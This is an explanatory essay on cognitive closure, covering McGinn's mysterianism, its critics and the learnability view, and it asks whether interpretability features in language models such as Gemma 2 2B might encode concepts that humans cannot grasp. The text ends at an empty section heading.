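# Cognitive closure and concepts beyond human grasp in superhuman AI systems

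## What does it mean for a concept to be beyond human grasp?

Cognitive closure is the idea, from the philosophy of mind, that a mind's makeup can permanently prevent it from grasping certain concepts. Dogs will never grasp the concept of a prime number, and some philosophers think that humans are likewise unable to understand parts of their own world. Others think that humans can learn any concept, given enough teaching and the right tools. The dispute began over consciousness and the limits of science. It is now also relevant to artificial neural networks, because they learn their own ways of categorizing the world during training, and people then have to make sense of those categories.

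A pattern of activity inside Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, shows the difficulty. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied this pattern, numbered 7541, in the model's layer 12. They gave a second language model five passages on which the pattern was active and asked what the passages had in common. When all five came from one document, the answers were specific, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music" or childhood trauma and its effect on mental health. When the five came from different documents, the answers were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", and none of the labels from either set covered the pattern as a whole.

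Yet the pattern does affect what Gemma writes. The researchers pushed the model's activity along the pattern, or along its opposite, while it continued a text, and had a language model judge which of the two patterns' earlier passages the continuation resembled. The judge could not tell in about 4% of cases when the passages came from the same document, and in 71% when they came from other documents. Sun and colleagues suspect that the pattern is a kind of register, a slot that holds the text's current main topic, such as casinos in one document and healthcare in the next, but they say they cannot rule out an abstract feature that nobody can interpret. They also point out that a label for any feature may be too specific when all the examples share a source, so some of the contrast may come from the method.

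Suppose that 7541 does stand for one thing. Perhaps the concept has no name yet. If the register guess is right, the concept is "whatever this document is mainly about right now", which is an ordinary idea once somebody spells it out. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect many such cases. They start from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and propose coining new words for the machine ones. Or perhaps nobody has learned the concept yet, but a person could with long practice, much as physics students slowly get a feel for quantum states. Or perhaps no human could learn it, however long they tried. A failed label looks the same in all three cases.

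### Concepts, features and labels

Interpretability researchers study what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does, because engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the model learns from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify again in different contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" are examples, but the survey adds that a concept need not have a natural human description, and that researchers have barely explored those that lack one. Others use the word more narrowly. *Position* (2025), which argues for using interpretability tools to discover unknown things, specifies concepts through natural-language descriptions. Taken strictly, that would rule out concepts that no words fit, so whether such concepts exist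 can be debated only under the wider definition.

A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that the network uses as a unit of representation. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, at each step. A single neuron often responds to several things that look unrelated to a person, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead of reading them one at a time, as they once hoped to do. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large stock of component patterns while using only a few of them at once. Pattern 7541 is one entry in a stock of about 16,000. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causal, meaning that turning it up or down changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. The pushing experiment on Gemma tested for this kind of effect.

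Training produces the patterns without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that naming is a separate step, in which a person or a model looks at the inputs on which a pattern is most active and writes a label, a short description of what they share. Since one autoencoder can yield hundreds of thousands of patterns, researchers leave most of this work to explainer models, AI systems that describe the inner parts of other AI systems. OpenAI introduced the practice in 2023, when it had GPT-4 write labels for single neurons of the older GPT-2. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the current procedure for autoencoder features. A language model reads samples of text on which the feature is active and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other samples, and the label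 is judged by how accurate those predictions are.

This test is sensible, but a concept can score well only if a short piece of prose can describe it. A feature could be perfectly regular and still score badly because no sentence states its rule. OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* noted that a neuron might represent a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, has no separate naming step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's model Claude to describe its own activations in English, with a second component that rebuilds the activations from the description. This checks the description more strictly, but the description must still be in English.

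A feature may also lack a label because it stands for nothing. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability experts sort 16,384 features of a larger Gemma model, using labels from three explainer models. By the experts' totals, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained and most of the rest were noise, meaning that the examples they were active on had no coherent pattern. These totals are rough, because each expert sorted only about a hundred features by hand and a classifier extended their judgements to the others. The classifier did far worse than the experts when Kim and colleagues compared both with a reference set.

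A lot of features are probably just noise. But an expert calls a feature noise after looking for a pattern and seeing none, and the expert would also see none if the feature represented a real concept that the expert lacked. Two cases show how much the judgment depends on the expert's search. For feature 582, one expert could find no common idea, tried the explainer models' suggestion ("careful examination of records"), and found several examples that did not match it. For feature 10361, another expert rejected the suggestion "missing" after finding few matches, then looked again, noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and accepted it.

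### McGinn's definition

The standard account of a concept that no human could ever learn comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if and only if its concept-forming procedures "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property. A mind is also closed to a theory if those procedures cannot bring it to understand the theory. McGinn used this definition to argue that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, but it applies to any subject.

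McGinn's definition of cognitive closure applies to kinds of mind, not to individuals. A property may be closed to rats but open to monkeys, or closed to monkeys but open to humans. Closed properties are still real. The invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum exist whether or not a given animal can form a concept of them. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because it never perceives atoms, and more time or effort would not help. It might well notice that the physical world needs explaining and stay puzzled forever. A closed property can also be simple. McGinn holds that people cannot conceive of the experience a bat has when it echolocates, which he counts as a simple property.

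McGinn distinguishes relative from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others cannot. Elementary arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to people. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. McGinn supposes that most closed problems are only relatively closed, but he leaves the question open for consciousness. If a neural network really has a concept, any human closure to that concept must be relative, because at least one system can form it.

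In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017), who are critics of McGinn, spell out three conditions for showing that people are closed to something. They find these conditions in McGinn's own account, though mostly unstated.

- **The obstacle lies in the mind.** Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but that is down to where the observer sits, and an alien with better faculties would be no better off.
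- **It holds in principle.** Things that people will never find out for lack of time, money or interest do not count. Vlerick and Boudry borrow a contrast here from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who calls a question a problem if people could solve it and a mystery if they could not.
- **It is complete.** A closed mind cannot come up with a true theory or description of the thing at all.

Feature 7541 is far from meeting these conditions. If it is noise, there is no concept to grasp. It may also be an artifact of the autoencoder. Sun and colleagues warn that, for features active as often as this one, the autoencoder may divide up the network's activity differently from the network itself. And if the concept only lacks a name, or someone patient enough to study it, humans could still grasp it in principle. An unlabelled feature might be a reason to start investigating closure, but it is little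 evidence of closure by itself.

### Having a theory and grasping it

The condition of completeness is ambiguous because McGinn's definition uses the words "grasp" and "understanding", and either can mean two things. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish the two meanings. Representational access is the ability to produce a true description or theory of something. Imaginative grasp is intuitive comprehension of the description once one has it. People can have either without the other, since access relates a theory to the world while grasp relates it to a mind.

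Boudry and colleagues use the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Anyone can calculate with one. Each corner can be written as a list of four digits, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in a single digit, so four edges meet at every corner, and since each edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Similar counting gives 24 square faces. With lists of three digits, the method gives the 8 corners and 12 edges of an ordinary cube, which the reader can check against a die, but there is no such object to check for the tesseract. Mathematicians can describe a tesseract exactly, but Boudry and colleagues doubt that any of them can picture it the way everyone can picture a cube.

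Vlerick and Boudry had already set out the four combinations, with "psychological understanding" as their term for grasp:

| | With grasp | Without grasp |
|---|---|---|
| **With access** | People have the true theory and it makes intuitive sense to them, as with the cube. | People have the true theory and cannot make intuitive sense of it. Candidates are the tesseract and quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. |
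| **Without access** | People follow a theory perfectly well and the theory is false, as with Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre. | The true theory is out of reach, and nobody could make sense of it even if it arrived by magic. |

Ptolemy's readers lacked the true theory only for a time, so their case illustrates grasp without access rather than closure. The same combination is a constant risk in interpretability. For example, anyone can understand the label "careful examination of records", but it was wrong about feature 582. People would have access without grasp if they had a formula that predicted exactly when a feature is active but could not see what the examples have in common.

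Everyday speech suggests that everything in the right-hand column is beyond human grasp. Vlerick and Boudry say that only a lack of access amounts to cognitive closure, since McGinn's claim is that people cannot reach the true theory. On their reading, nobody is cognitively closed to the tesseract. They argue that McGinn is wrong to infer a lack of access from a lack of grasp.

Whether a concept is beyond human grasp also depends on which aids people are allowed. People cannot detect X-rays with their senses alone, but they can with photographic film. Boudry and colleagues apply the same distinction to thought, separating the bare brain from the brain with scaffolds, which are aids such as writing, mathematics, computers and other people. No climate scientist could model the climate unaided. They add that probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs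 boson, although the scientific community does. It is therefore easy to show that the bare brain is limited, and not very interesting. The claim worth disputing is that some concept would stay out of reach even with every scaffold people could ever build, presumably including explainer models.

Limits on understanding can also be hard or soft. A hard limit stops understanding altogether, while a soft limit makes each further step more difficult, which Boudry and colleagues compare to getting bogged down in a swamp. They think people are much more likely to meet soft limits, even with intuition. After years of exposure, specialists in general relativity acquire some feel for curved space-time, and experienced quantum physicists can often sense that a result is wrong before they have worked out why. McGinn's closure is a hard limit. A soft limit could still defeat people in practice if the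 next step took more time or effort than anyone could give, but it would not meet the condition that the obstacle holds in principle.

The closure view is that human minds cannot acquire some real concepts, whatever the training. The learnability view is that humans can acquire any concept, given enough time, explanation and tools.

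## Why might some concepts be closed to human minds?

The most detailed case for the closure view is McGinn's argument about the property of the brain that makes it conscious, which he calls P. He thinks P must exist, because brains produce consciousness and he rejects both miracles and brute facts that have no explanation. He compares consciousness with life. Living things came from lifeless matter, so some natural process must account for them, whether or not anyone can discover it. Likewise, he argues, there must be a true theory of consciousness, and P is part of it. He then examines the ways people form concepts and argues that none leads to P.

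### McGinn's argument about consciousness

One way is introspection, or attending to one's own experience. Someone with toothache knows directly what the pain is like, but nothing in the pain shows how it depends on nerve cells, and McGinn thinks no amount of careful attention would reveal this. Analysing the concept of pain would not help either, just as nobody could discover how life arose from matter by reflecting on the concept of life.

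The other way is perception, which includes everything people learn by examining brains. A surgeon who looks into an open skull sees shapes, colours and textures, but not what the patient is feeling. McGinn argues that the senses present things only as laid out in space, and that no arrangement of things in space could make it clear why a brain is conscious. By contrast, he says, molecules can explain why water flows because both are in space and the molecules make up the water. He invites the reader to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would explain consciousness in the same way, and predicts that the reader will fail.

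People have concepts of things they cannot perceive, such as atoms, so McGinn also has to show that they could not reach P by inference. He relies on what he calls a principle of homogeneity, according to which the concepts people introduce to explain their observations are of the same general kind as the observations. For example, they get the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. Even if scientists reason more freely than that, McGinn says, they introduce only what their data require. Data about the brain are physical, and physical explanations are enough to account for them. A scientist who had only these data to explain would never need to bring in consciousness, and so would never need P.

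McGinn's argument depends mostly on this step, because science usually gets past the limits of the senses by inference. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, questions whether people must be ignorant of the link between brain and mind just because neither introspection alone nor perception alone can show it. Researchers can combine the two by recording what volunteers say they feel alongside what a scanner shows, then looking for something that explains the match. McGinn's principle covers only inference from brain data, so it does not rule this out. He could reply that neither physical concepts nor concepts of experience would supply the new concept needed to explain the combined data, but that is a claim about how inventive people can be, and his 1989 paper gives little argument for it. Bevandić thinks people may lack the right concepts only for now, and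 that a breakthrough on some other problem could provide them.

Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, raises a problem for the perception step. If nothing spatial can explain consciousness, then P is not spatial. But philosophers call Descartes's theory of an immaterial mind non-naturalistic precisely because it holds that nothing spatial could explain consciousness. So McGinn's reason for thinking P is out of reach undermines his assumption that P is natural. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, replies that there is no contradiction. McGinn could avoid the problem by saying that P is spatial but people cannot think of it that way. That would keep the explanation natural, but he would then need a new reason why studying the brain could never lead to it.

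McGinn's second argument builds on his example of the bat. People can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so humans lack the concept of the bat's experience just as someone blind from birth lacks the concept of seeing red. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience, and nobody could understand that explanation without the concept of that experience. Since humans cannot have that concept, they cannot have the full theory.

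Even if this argument works, it only rules out a theory that covers every conscious creature, and leaves open a theory of human consciousness. It also assumes that a person who understands the theory must know what the bat's experience is like, which a critic could deny. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, suggests that people can refer to bat experience even though they lack the concept of it, because it exists around them and affects them. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position when they refer to Gemma's pattern 7541 by its number without knowing what it stands for.

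### Is bafflement evidence?

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of inferring a lack of access from a lack of grasp, based on how he describes the problem. In his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, he writes of the head spinning and of bizarre theories looming, which are descriptions of a confused thinker. Such confusion has not stopped science before. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. McGinn himself grants that people have access to modern physics, however strange it seems. Vlerick and Boudry argue that to establish closure, he would have to show that no possible future science could reach P, yet he shows no interest in what neuroscientists have found so far.

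This is a good objection to the perception step, which depends on what a reader can imagine. It is weaker against the inference step, because there McGinn asks where a concept of P could come from. He also suggests that if God revealed P to people, the link between brain and mind would make sense to them. So he treats bafflement as a symptom of a missing concept, but it could have other causes.

Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu's (2020) reply, *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi* (an evaluation of McGinn's closure thesis), defends McGinn on different grounds, arguing that nobody has real access to a theory without grasping it. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could read out Newton's physics, and a child might know every statement in the theory of relativity without seeing how they relate. Neither child understands the theory, so possessing a true theory is not enough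 for real access to it, and Vlerick and Boudry's case of access without grasp does not threaten McGinn's thesis.

Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu is right about the children, but the answer conflates seeing how the parts of a theory support each other and apply to the world with feeling that it all makes sense. A physicist who uses Schrödinger's equation to predict an experiment has the first, and may never have the second. Vlerick and Boudry already require the first, since they say that understanding takes a connected web of claims that fits the facts. McGinn therefore needs to show that people could never work with a theory of consciousness the way physicists work with quantum theory. Neither his argument nor this defence of it shows this.

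### Limits built into a mind

In 1989 McGinn did not think that closure explained every hard problem in philosophy, and he suggested that the concept of free will was simply incoherent. But *Problems in Philosophy* (McGinn, 1993) extends the closure view from consciousness to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge. Such a wide claim needs a cause that is not specific to brains, so McGinn offers a conjecture about how people understand anything, which he calls Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings, or CALM. People understand a complex thing by starting with simple parts and learning the laws by which the parts combine. This is how chemists understand molecules and mechanics understand engines. McGinn claims that conscious states are not products of brain parts in this sense, so a mind that always thinks in terms of parts and laws will never explain them.

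The conjecture describes a lot of science, but quantum theory is a hard case for it. When two particles are entangled, nobody can work out their joint state from their individual states, yet physicists can describe that joint state exactly. A defender of McGinn might say that the mathematics they use is itself built up from simple parts by rules. But if that is enough to count, then almost anything people can write down counts, and it is hard to see why a theory of consciousness should be an exception. The conjecture also gives little reason to expect that people are closed to the workings of a neural network, which is a set of simple parts combined by known rules of arithmetic. Networks are hard to understand because they have so many parts, which is a different obstacle from the one the conjecture describes.

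The philosopher Jerry Fodor had made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Any mind needs some built-in structure to think at all, and any such structure will allow some thoughts and exclude others. Fodor called minds limited in this way epistemically bounded. Noam Chomsky reached his division between problems and mysteries by similar reasoning about language. Children learn human languages quickly because they are born ready for languages of a certain form, and the same readiness makes them bad at learning languages of other forms. Chomsky suspected that the faculties that make people good at some tasks often make them poor at others. He suggested that people might never understand the causes of human behaviour.

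McGinn illustrates how such a limit might feel from the inside. He imagines intelligent beings who understand gaps between objects but cannot form the idea of a gap within one. They see that a lump of material can shrink when squeezed, and they want to know how. They can never find the answer, which is that its particles move closer together. They might decide that compression is a miracle or a brute fact, or that it throws the whole idea of material objects into doubt. The problem is simple physics, and it is hard for them only because they cannot form the concept they need to solve it.

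A mind that is badly suited to a subject can sometimes master it anyway. McGinn calls this poor fit bias, a weaker condition than closure, and compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, on which a blade made for one job will sometimes do another. People might learn a language that does not suit their language faculty by working out its grammar slowly, as scientists work out a theory. Bias becomes closure only if none of a mind's faculties, alone or together, can master the subject. Diana Pérez argues that McGinn's argument from the mind's separate faculties is inconclusive. McGinn notes that closure does not depend on such faculties, since a single general-purpose learning system could also meet questions too complex for it.

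Fodor's argument is hard to reject in outline, but it doesn't identify the excluded thoughts. They might include the nature of consciousness, or they might be thoughts that no true theory needs. The argument also concerns the unaided mind. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that the brain is a limited organ, like the stomach, but denies that closure follows. Scaffolds are the obvious reason to doubt that it does, and the learnability view relies on them heavily.

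Thomas Nagel argues in *The View From Nowhere* (1986) that there could be properties people can never grasp. If the world does not depend on human thought, nothing guarantees that human thought can take in all of it. Demircioğlu accepts this, although he objects to McGinn's claim that P is not spatial. He adds that this realism only makes closure possible and does not show that people are closed to anything in particular. Nagel is more hopeful than McGinn about consciousness, because he thinks people might develop an objective way of describing experience that they could share with creatures whose experiences differ from theirs. McGinn doubts that this would help, because a description that left out the subjective side of experience could not explain how that side depends on the brain.

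### The comparison with animals

The limits of other animals' minds make human cognitive closure seem plausible. A monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. Humans are animals too, and it would be surprising if ours were the one species to have evolved a mind that can grasp every concept.

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel have both objected that the comparison between humans and other animals fails. In Kriegel's 2003 version, as Bevandić describes it, rats do not understand trigonometry, but trigonometric questions never arise for them. Humans do ask how the brain produces consciousness, so their position is different. Demircioğlu (2016) defends the comparison in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*. He separates closure that involves language from closure that does not, and argues that Dennett and Kriegel's objection does not apply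 to the second kind. Bevandić reports an example from Demircioğlu's reply to Kriegel. Colour-blind animals are closed to redness because of the way they see, regardless of whether they could understand a question about it. Humans might be closed to some property in a similar way.

The example of a colour-blind animal supports the comparison between animals and humans only weakly, because it shows that a creature's makeup can cut it off from an experience. McGinn himself says that a mind can form a concept of something it cannot perceive, and people know a great deal about ultraviolet light without seeing it. To show that a creature's makeup can also put a theory out of reach, the comparison needs cases like the monkey that cannot understand electrons. But the monkey also lacks language, mathematics and teachers, and anyone who thinks these make a difference in kind will not accept that humans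 are in the monkey's position.

Kriegel's objection also applies only to questions that people already ask. If some concepts are so foreign that people cannot even ask about them, people would be in the same position with those concepts as rats are with trigonometry, and would feel no puzzlement.

### Can people understand a question and be closed to its answer?

Kriegel's main argument starts from the logic of questions, in which a question is defined by its set of possible answers. Nobody fully understands "Does John love Mary?" without understanding both "John loves Mary" and "John does not love Mary". To understand "What is John's weight?", a person need not know the right answer but must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. Kriegel holds that problems and solutions work the same way, so if people could not conceive of a solution to the problem of consciousness,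 they could not fully understand the problem. He concludes that McGinn's position is incoherent, because McGinn says that people can see the problem but can never conceive of the solution.

Demircioğlu (2017), in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, finds the argument unconvincing, and Bevandić sets out several of his examples. A child can understand the question "Where is it?" without being able to follow every possible answer, since some might involve the theory of relativity. Someone who can count only to ten and has never heard of pounds can still understand a question about John's weight. A colour-blind person can ask what it is like to see red. People also have a rough idea of what an answer about consciousness should do. McGinn says it would explain how brains produce consciousness as plainly as biologists explain how the liver produces bile.

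These examples show that Kriegel's principle is too strong. A weaker version is consistent with them, because the child knows that the answer must be a place, and the person who counts to ten knows that it must be an amount. For consciousness, it is less clear what kind of thing the answer has to be. Demircioğlu further replies that if people do not fully understand the problem, closure itself could be the reason, because they would lack the concepts needed to state it properly.

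In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn similarly thinks that people are completely closed to the solution of the mind–body problem and partly closed to the question. They ask how the mind "depends on" the brain or "emerges from" it, but they borrowed these words from other subjects, such as buildings and chemistry. Humans may have no concept for the real relation. McGinn expects such borderline cases because, if there are thousands of questions that humans cannot ask at all, there are probably some that they can ask only badly.

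That answers Kriegel, but once McGinn admits that people cannot state the problem properly, their failure to solve it becomes weaker evidence for closure, because a badly formed question may have no answer. Vlerick and Boudry compare such a question to asking how an eternal soul enters and leaves a mortal body, which nobody will ever explain, because it does not happen. McGinn's 1993 book allows for this by distinguishing mysteries, whose answers exist but are out of a creature's reach, from illusions, which are questions that suggest a kind of answer that does not exist. The two would feel much the same to the person asking.

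### The limits of language and mathematics

The physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks what people can ever discover about things they cannot conceive of. Part of his argument is that intelligence uses an organism's resources, so there is no reason to expect evolution to produce more of it than benefits the organism. He adds that every other known species seems to have narrow intellectual limits. In an excerpt from his related essay, *A sliver of reality*, published by the Santa Fe Institute, he says he suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the metal of its food can comes from processed rocks.

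Wolpert thinks that the aids that are supposed to lift humans above this condition may enlarge abilities people already have without adding any of a new kind. Human language is, in his words, "horribly limited", and mathematics may share its limits, because people write all of it as finite strings of symbols. If such strings cannot capture some part of reality, mathematics cannot describe it. He also draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and on the result that no ordinary computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An imaginary machine with an "oracle" that answered this question could not answer some new questions of the same sort, and the same would be true of each more powerful machine, without end.

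Wolpert offers this as a series of questions more than as a proof, and some of the steps are loose. The results in logic concern what a system can prove or compute. A mathematician can fully understand a statement that the axioms do not settle, so Gödel's theorem does not give an example of a concept that people cannot grasp. The point about finite strings also applies to computers. A neural network is a finite list of numbers plus a finite program for using them, so if it has a concept, a finite string of symbols specifies that concept, even if no one can read the string. People and today's AI systems would therefore share this limit, if it exists. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Wolpert suggests two possible ways past it: contact with alien intelligence, or building a "hyper-computer" to investigate what its makers cannot comprehend.

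### Would more intelligence help?

McGinn's argument implies that a machine could exceed human intelligence and still fail to understand consciousness. In footnote 17 of his 1989 paper, he writes that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the limit he describes. Humanity's descendants could have far larger brains and still not understand consciousness, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. He thinks the difficulty comes from the type of problem rather than its complexity. The true theory may be quite simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language, which people understand better.

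On McGinn's account, a more capable machine escapes the human limit only if it forms its concepts differently. People do not seem to get their mathematical concepts from perception or introspection, and a mind that thought about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers might easily find the connection between them. McGinn says he can "just about make sense of" such a mind, and compares it to God's. If no such mind is possible, the closure is absolute, which he says would not surprise him. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) goes further. It describes a machine that starts with no concepts and builds them all by finding patterns in the signals it receives. Such a machine could never explain the signals in terms of the objects it had built out of them, and the paper concludes that any cognitive system able to represent its own signals would hit the same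 barrier, whatever its origin.

McGinn still holds that the link between mind and brain is real and permanently beyond human understanding, according to a Closer To Truth summary he verified in June 2026. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he calls closure "a biological law" but admits that the proposed explanations for it "are not very impressive". Without knowing what causes a limit, nobody can say which other systems, including machines, share it.

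McGinn's point about intelligence in footnote 17 applies only where the way of forming concepts is itself the obstacle. He also allows that a theory could be out of reach because it is too complex for a finite mind, and a larger mind of the same kind could overcome that limit. It is hard to say whether neural networks form concepts differently enough from humans to matter. They learn by adjusting large collections of numbers until their outputs improve, and they have no human body or senses. But a language model learns mostly from text written by people who already had the concepts in it. A model trained on something other than human writing, such as games it played against itself, would be a better place to look for concepts of a new kind, even if it were less capable overall.

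## Why might people be able to learn any concept?

A long record of scientific success shows only that people could learn the concepts they have learned so far, so the learnability view needs a more general argument. The physicist David Deutsch compares people to universal computers, and the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a way of thinking nobody could translate makes no sense. If either is right, people can learn any concept. The arguments from scaffolds and child psychology show that people can get far beyond the minds they start with, but some concepts might still be out of reach.

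### People as universal explainers

An adding machine cannot play chess unless someone rebuilds it. In a 1937 paper, Alan Turing described a machine that could imitate any other machine when given a description of it. Modern computers work on the same principle. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) explains that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Computer scientists call this universality.

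Very simple systems can be universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, which works on a row of black and white squares. To write the next row, a person looks at each square and its two neighbours. The square becomes white if all three have the same colour, or if only the left neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes black. Rule 110 is universal given a suitable starting row and enough paper, so anyone who can colour in squares can carry out any computation that a computer can, only much more slowly.

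Deutsch thinks people are universal in a related sense, as explainers. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If human brains lack only speed and memory, Deutsch says, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something that no automation could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch also guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person. If so, no AI could understand anything that people are inherently unable to understand.

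In Naval's 2023 interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that people "have what it takes", but that they may miss a solution right under their noses or destroy themselves first. He therefore does not predict that they will find every explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on Deutsch's account of explanation and proposes explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand what capable networks have learned.

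The part of the argument about speed and memory works only if people understand the result once the calculation is finished, and they may not. Gemma 2 2B, the model that contains pattern 7541, has more than two billion adjustable numbers, and producing a word takes at least one multiplication for nearly all of them. A person with a list of these numbers could do the multiplications by hand, but at one per second, without sleep, the first word would take more than sixty years. The person would then have the right word without knowing why the model produces it, and would have worked out how active pattern 7541 was without learning what it stands for.

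The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man in a closed room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A common reply is that the man, the book and the paper together understand Chinese. One commenter in the online discussion of Deutsch accepts this kind of reply for a person with a pencil, but notes that the whole system would then have the understanding, and the person might have none. The commenter adds that a kindergartner could learn every move in Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, without knowing why anyone would make those moves.

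Deutsch can accept all this, since he discusses differences of kind separately from speed and memory. But then his case depends on the charge of supernaturalism, which does not fit McGinn, who says that consciousness has a natural explanation that people cannot reach. Deutsch's stronger objection is that such claims are arbitrary, because anyone could declare anything to be explicable only to superhumans. That is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing that people cannot grasp some particular thing, but it gives no reason to believe that they can grasp everything.

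The analogy is also incomplete because nobody has defined the steps of explanation. Turing defined a step of computation exactly, which let him prove that his machine can imitate every other machine of its type. Without a similar definition for explanation, nobody can prove that a mind able to produce some explanations can produce all of them.

Rule and Piantadosi offer a way to close this gap by assuming that the mind is a computation, which makes every concept a computation too. A universal mind with unlimited memory and time could then express every concept. They hold that people can not only colour in squares but also build and analyse any computation. If they are right, the basic vocabulary of human thought excludes nothing that a neural network could represent. But they stress that real people have little memory and time. Their assumption also would not persuade McGinn about the bat,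 because a person could compute everything that happens in a bat's brain and perhaps still not know what echolocation is like.

### Adding one aid to another

Boudry and colleagues' main argument is that scaffolds combine. Writing allows long calculations, long calculations helped people design computers, and computers now help large groups of scientists work on a single problem. Each new scaffold works alongside the older ones and helps people build the next, so nobody can list in advance what they will make possible together. Boudry and colleagues also compare humans with universal computers, and other animals with adding machines, but their main argument does not depend on this comparison.

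A story about alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago illustrates the danger of guessing what humans can't learn. The aliens note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. They conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or the wave functions of quantum theory unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since then, and humans now understand both.

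Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on the closure view. To show that people will never understand consciousness, McGinn would have to show that no combination of aids, including ones not yet invented, would bring them any closer. They say he would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not match. But McGinn holds that people cannot know what consciousness is.

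Their test case is quantum mechanics, which is very far from everyday thinking. The theory gives each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, and squaring its size gives the outcome's probability. Suppose a half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light between two routes, and a second such mirror brings the routes together in front of two detectors. For one of the detectors, the amplitude might be ½ by the first route and −½ by the second. If someone blocks the second route, a photon reaches that detector with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. With both routes open, the amplitudes add up to ½ − ½ = 0, so no photon ever arrives. If the routes contributed ordinary probabilities, which are never negative, opening a second route could never make arrival less likely.

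Students can do this arithmetic long before it makes sense to them. Boudry and colleagues describe how physicists then build an imaginative grasp of the theory, mostly through metaphors. Amplitudes behave a lot like waves, and anyone who has watched ripples on a pond knows that a crest and a trough can cancel. Some metaphors are temporary. A teacher may start with an atom that looks like a small solar system, show where this picture fails, and move on to a better one. Metaphors can also build on earlier ones. The solar system was once a strange idea too, and Newton made it easier to accept by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

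Physicists can also rewrite the mathematics. Wigner functions, for example, give the same predictions as wave functions but look much more like ordinary probabilities, except that they can be negative. Few physicists learn to use them, but those who do gain another set of intuitions. Boudry and colleagues accept that even experts may never have a complete intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics, but see this as a soft limit.

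All this is a strong reason not to infer a permanent limit from the present state of human tools. But it does not establish the learnability view, because a process can go on forever and still miss things. Someone who starts at 2 and keeps adding 2 will always get new numbers but never reach 7. Scaffolds might likewise keep adding to what people can understand and still leave some concepts out of reach.

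Nobody could survey all possible future aids, so proponents of the closure view could not meet this burden of proof even if they were right. Proponents of the learnability view could not meet a matching burden either, since nobody can show that some combination of aids will work for every concept. Boudry and colleagues concede that people may never fully represent some parts of reality, and say it would be hubris to assume otherwise. They conclude that pessimism is premature, and the quantum case supports that.

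### When the aid does the understanding

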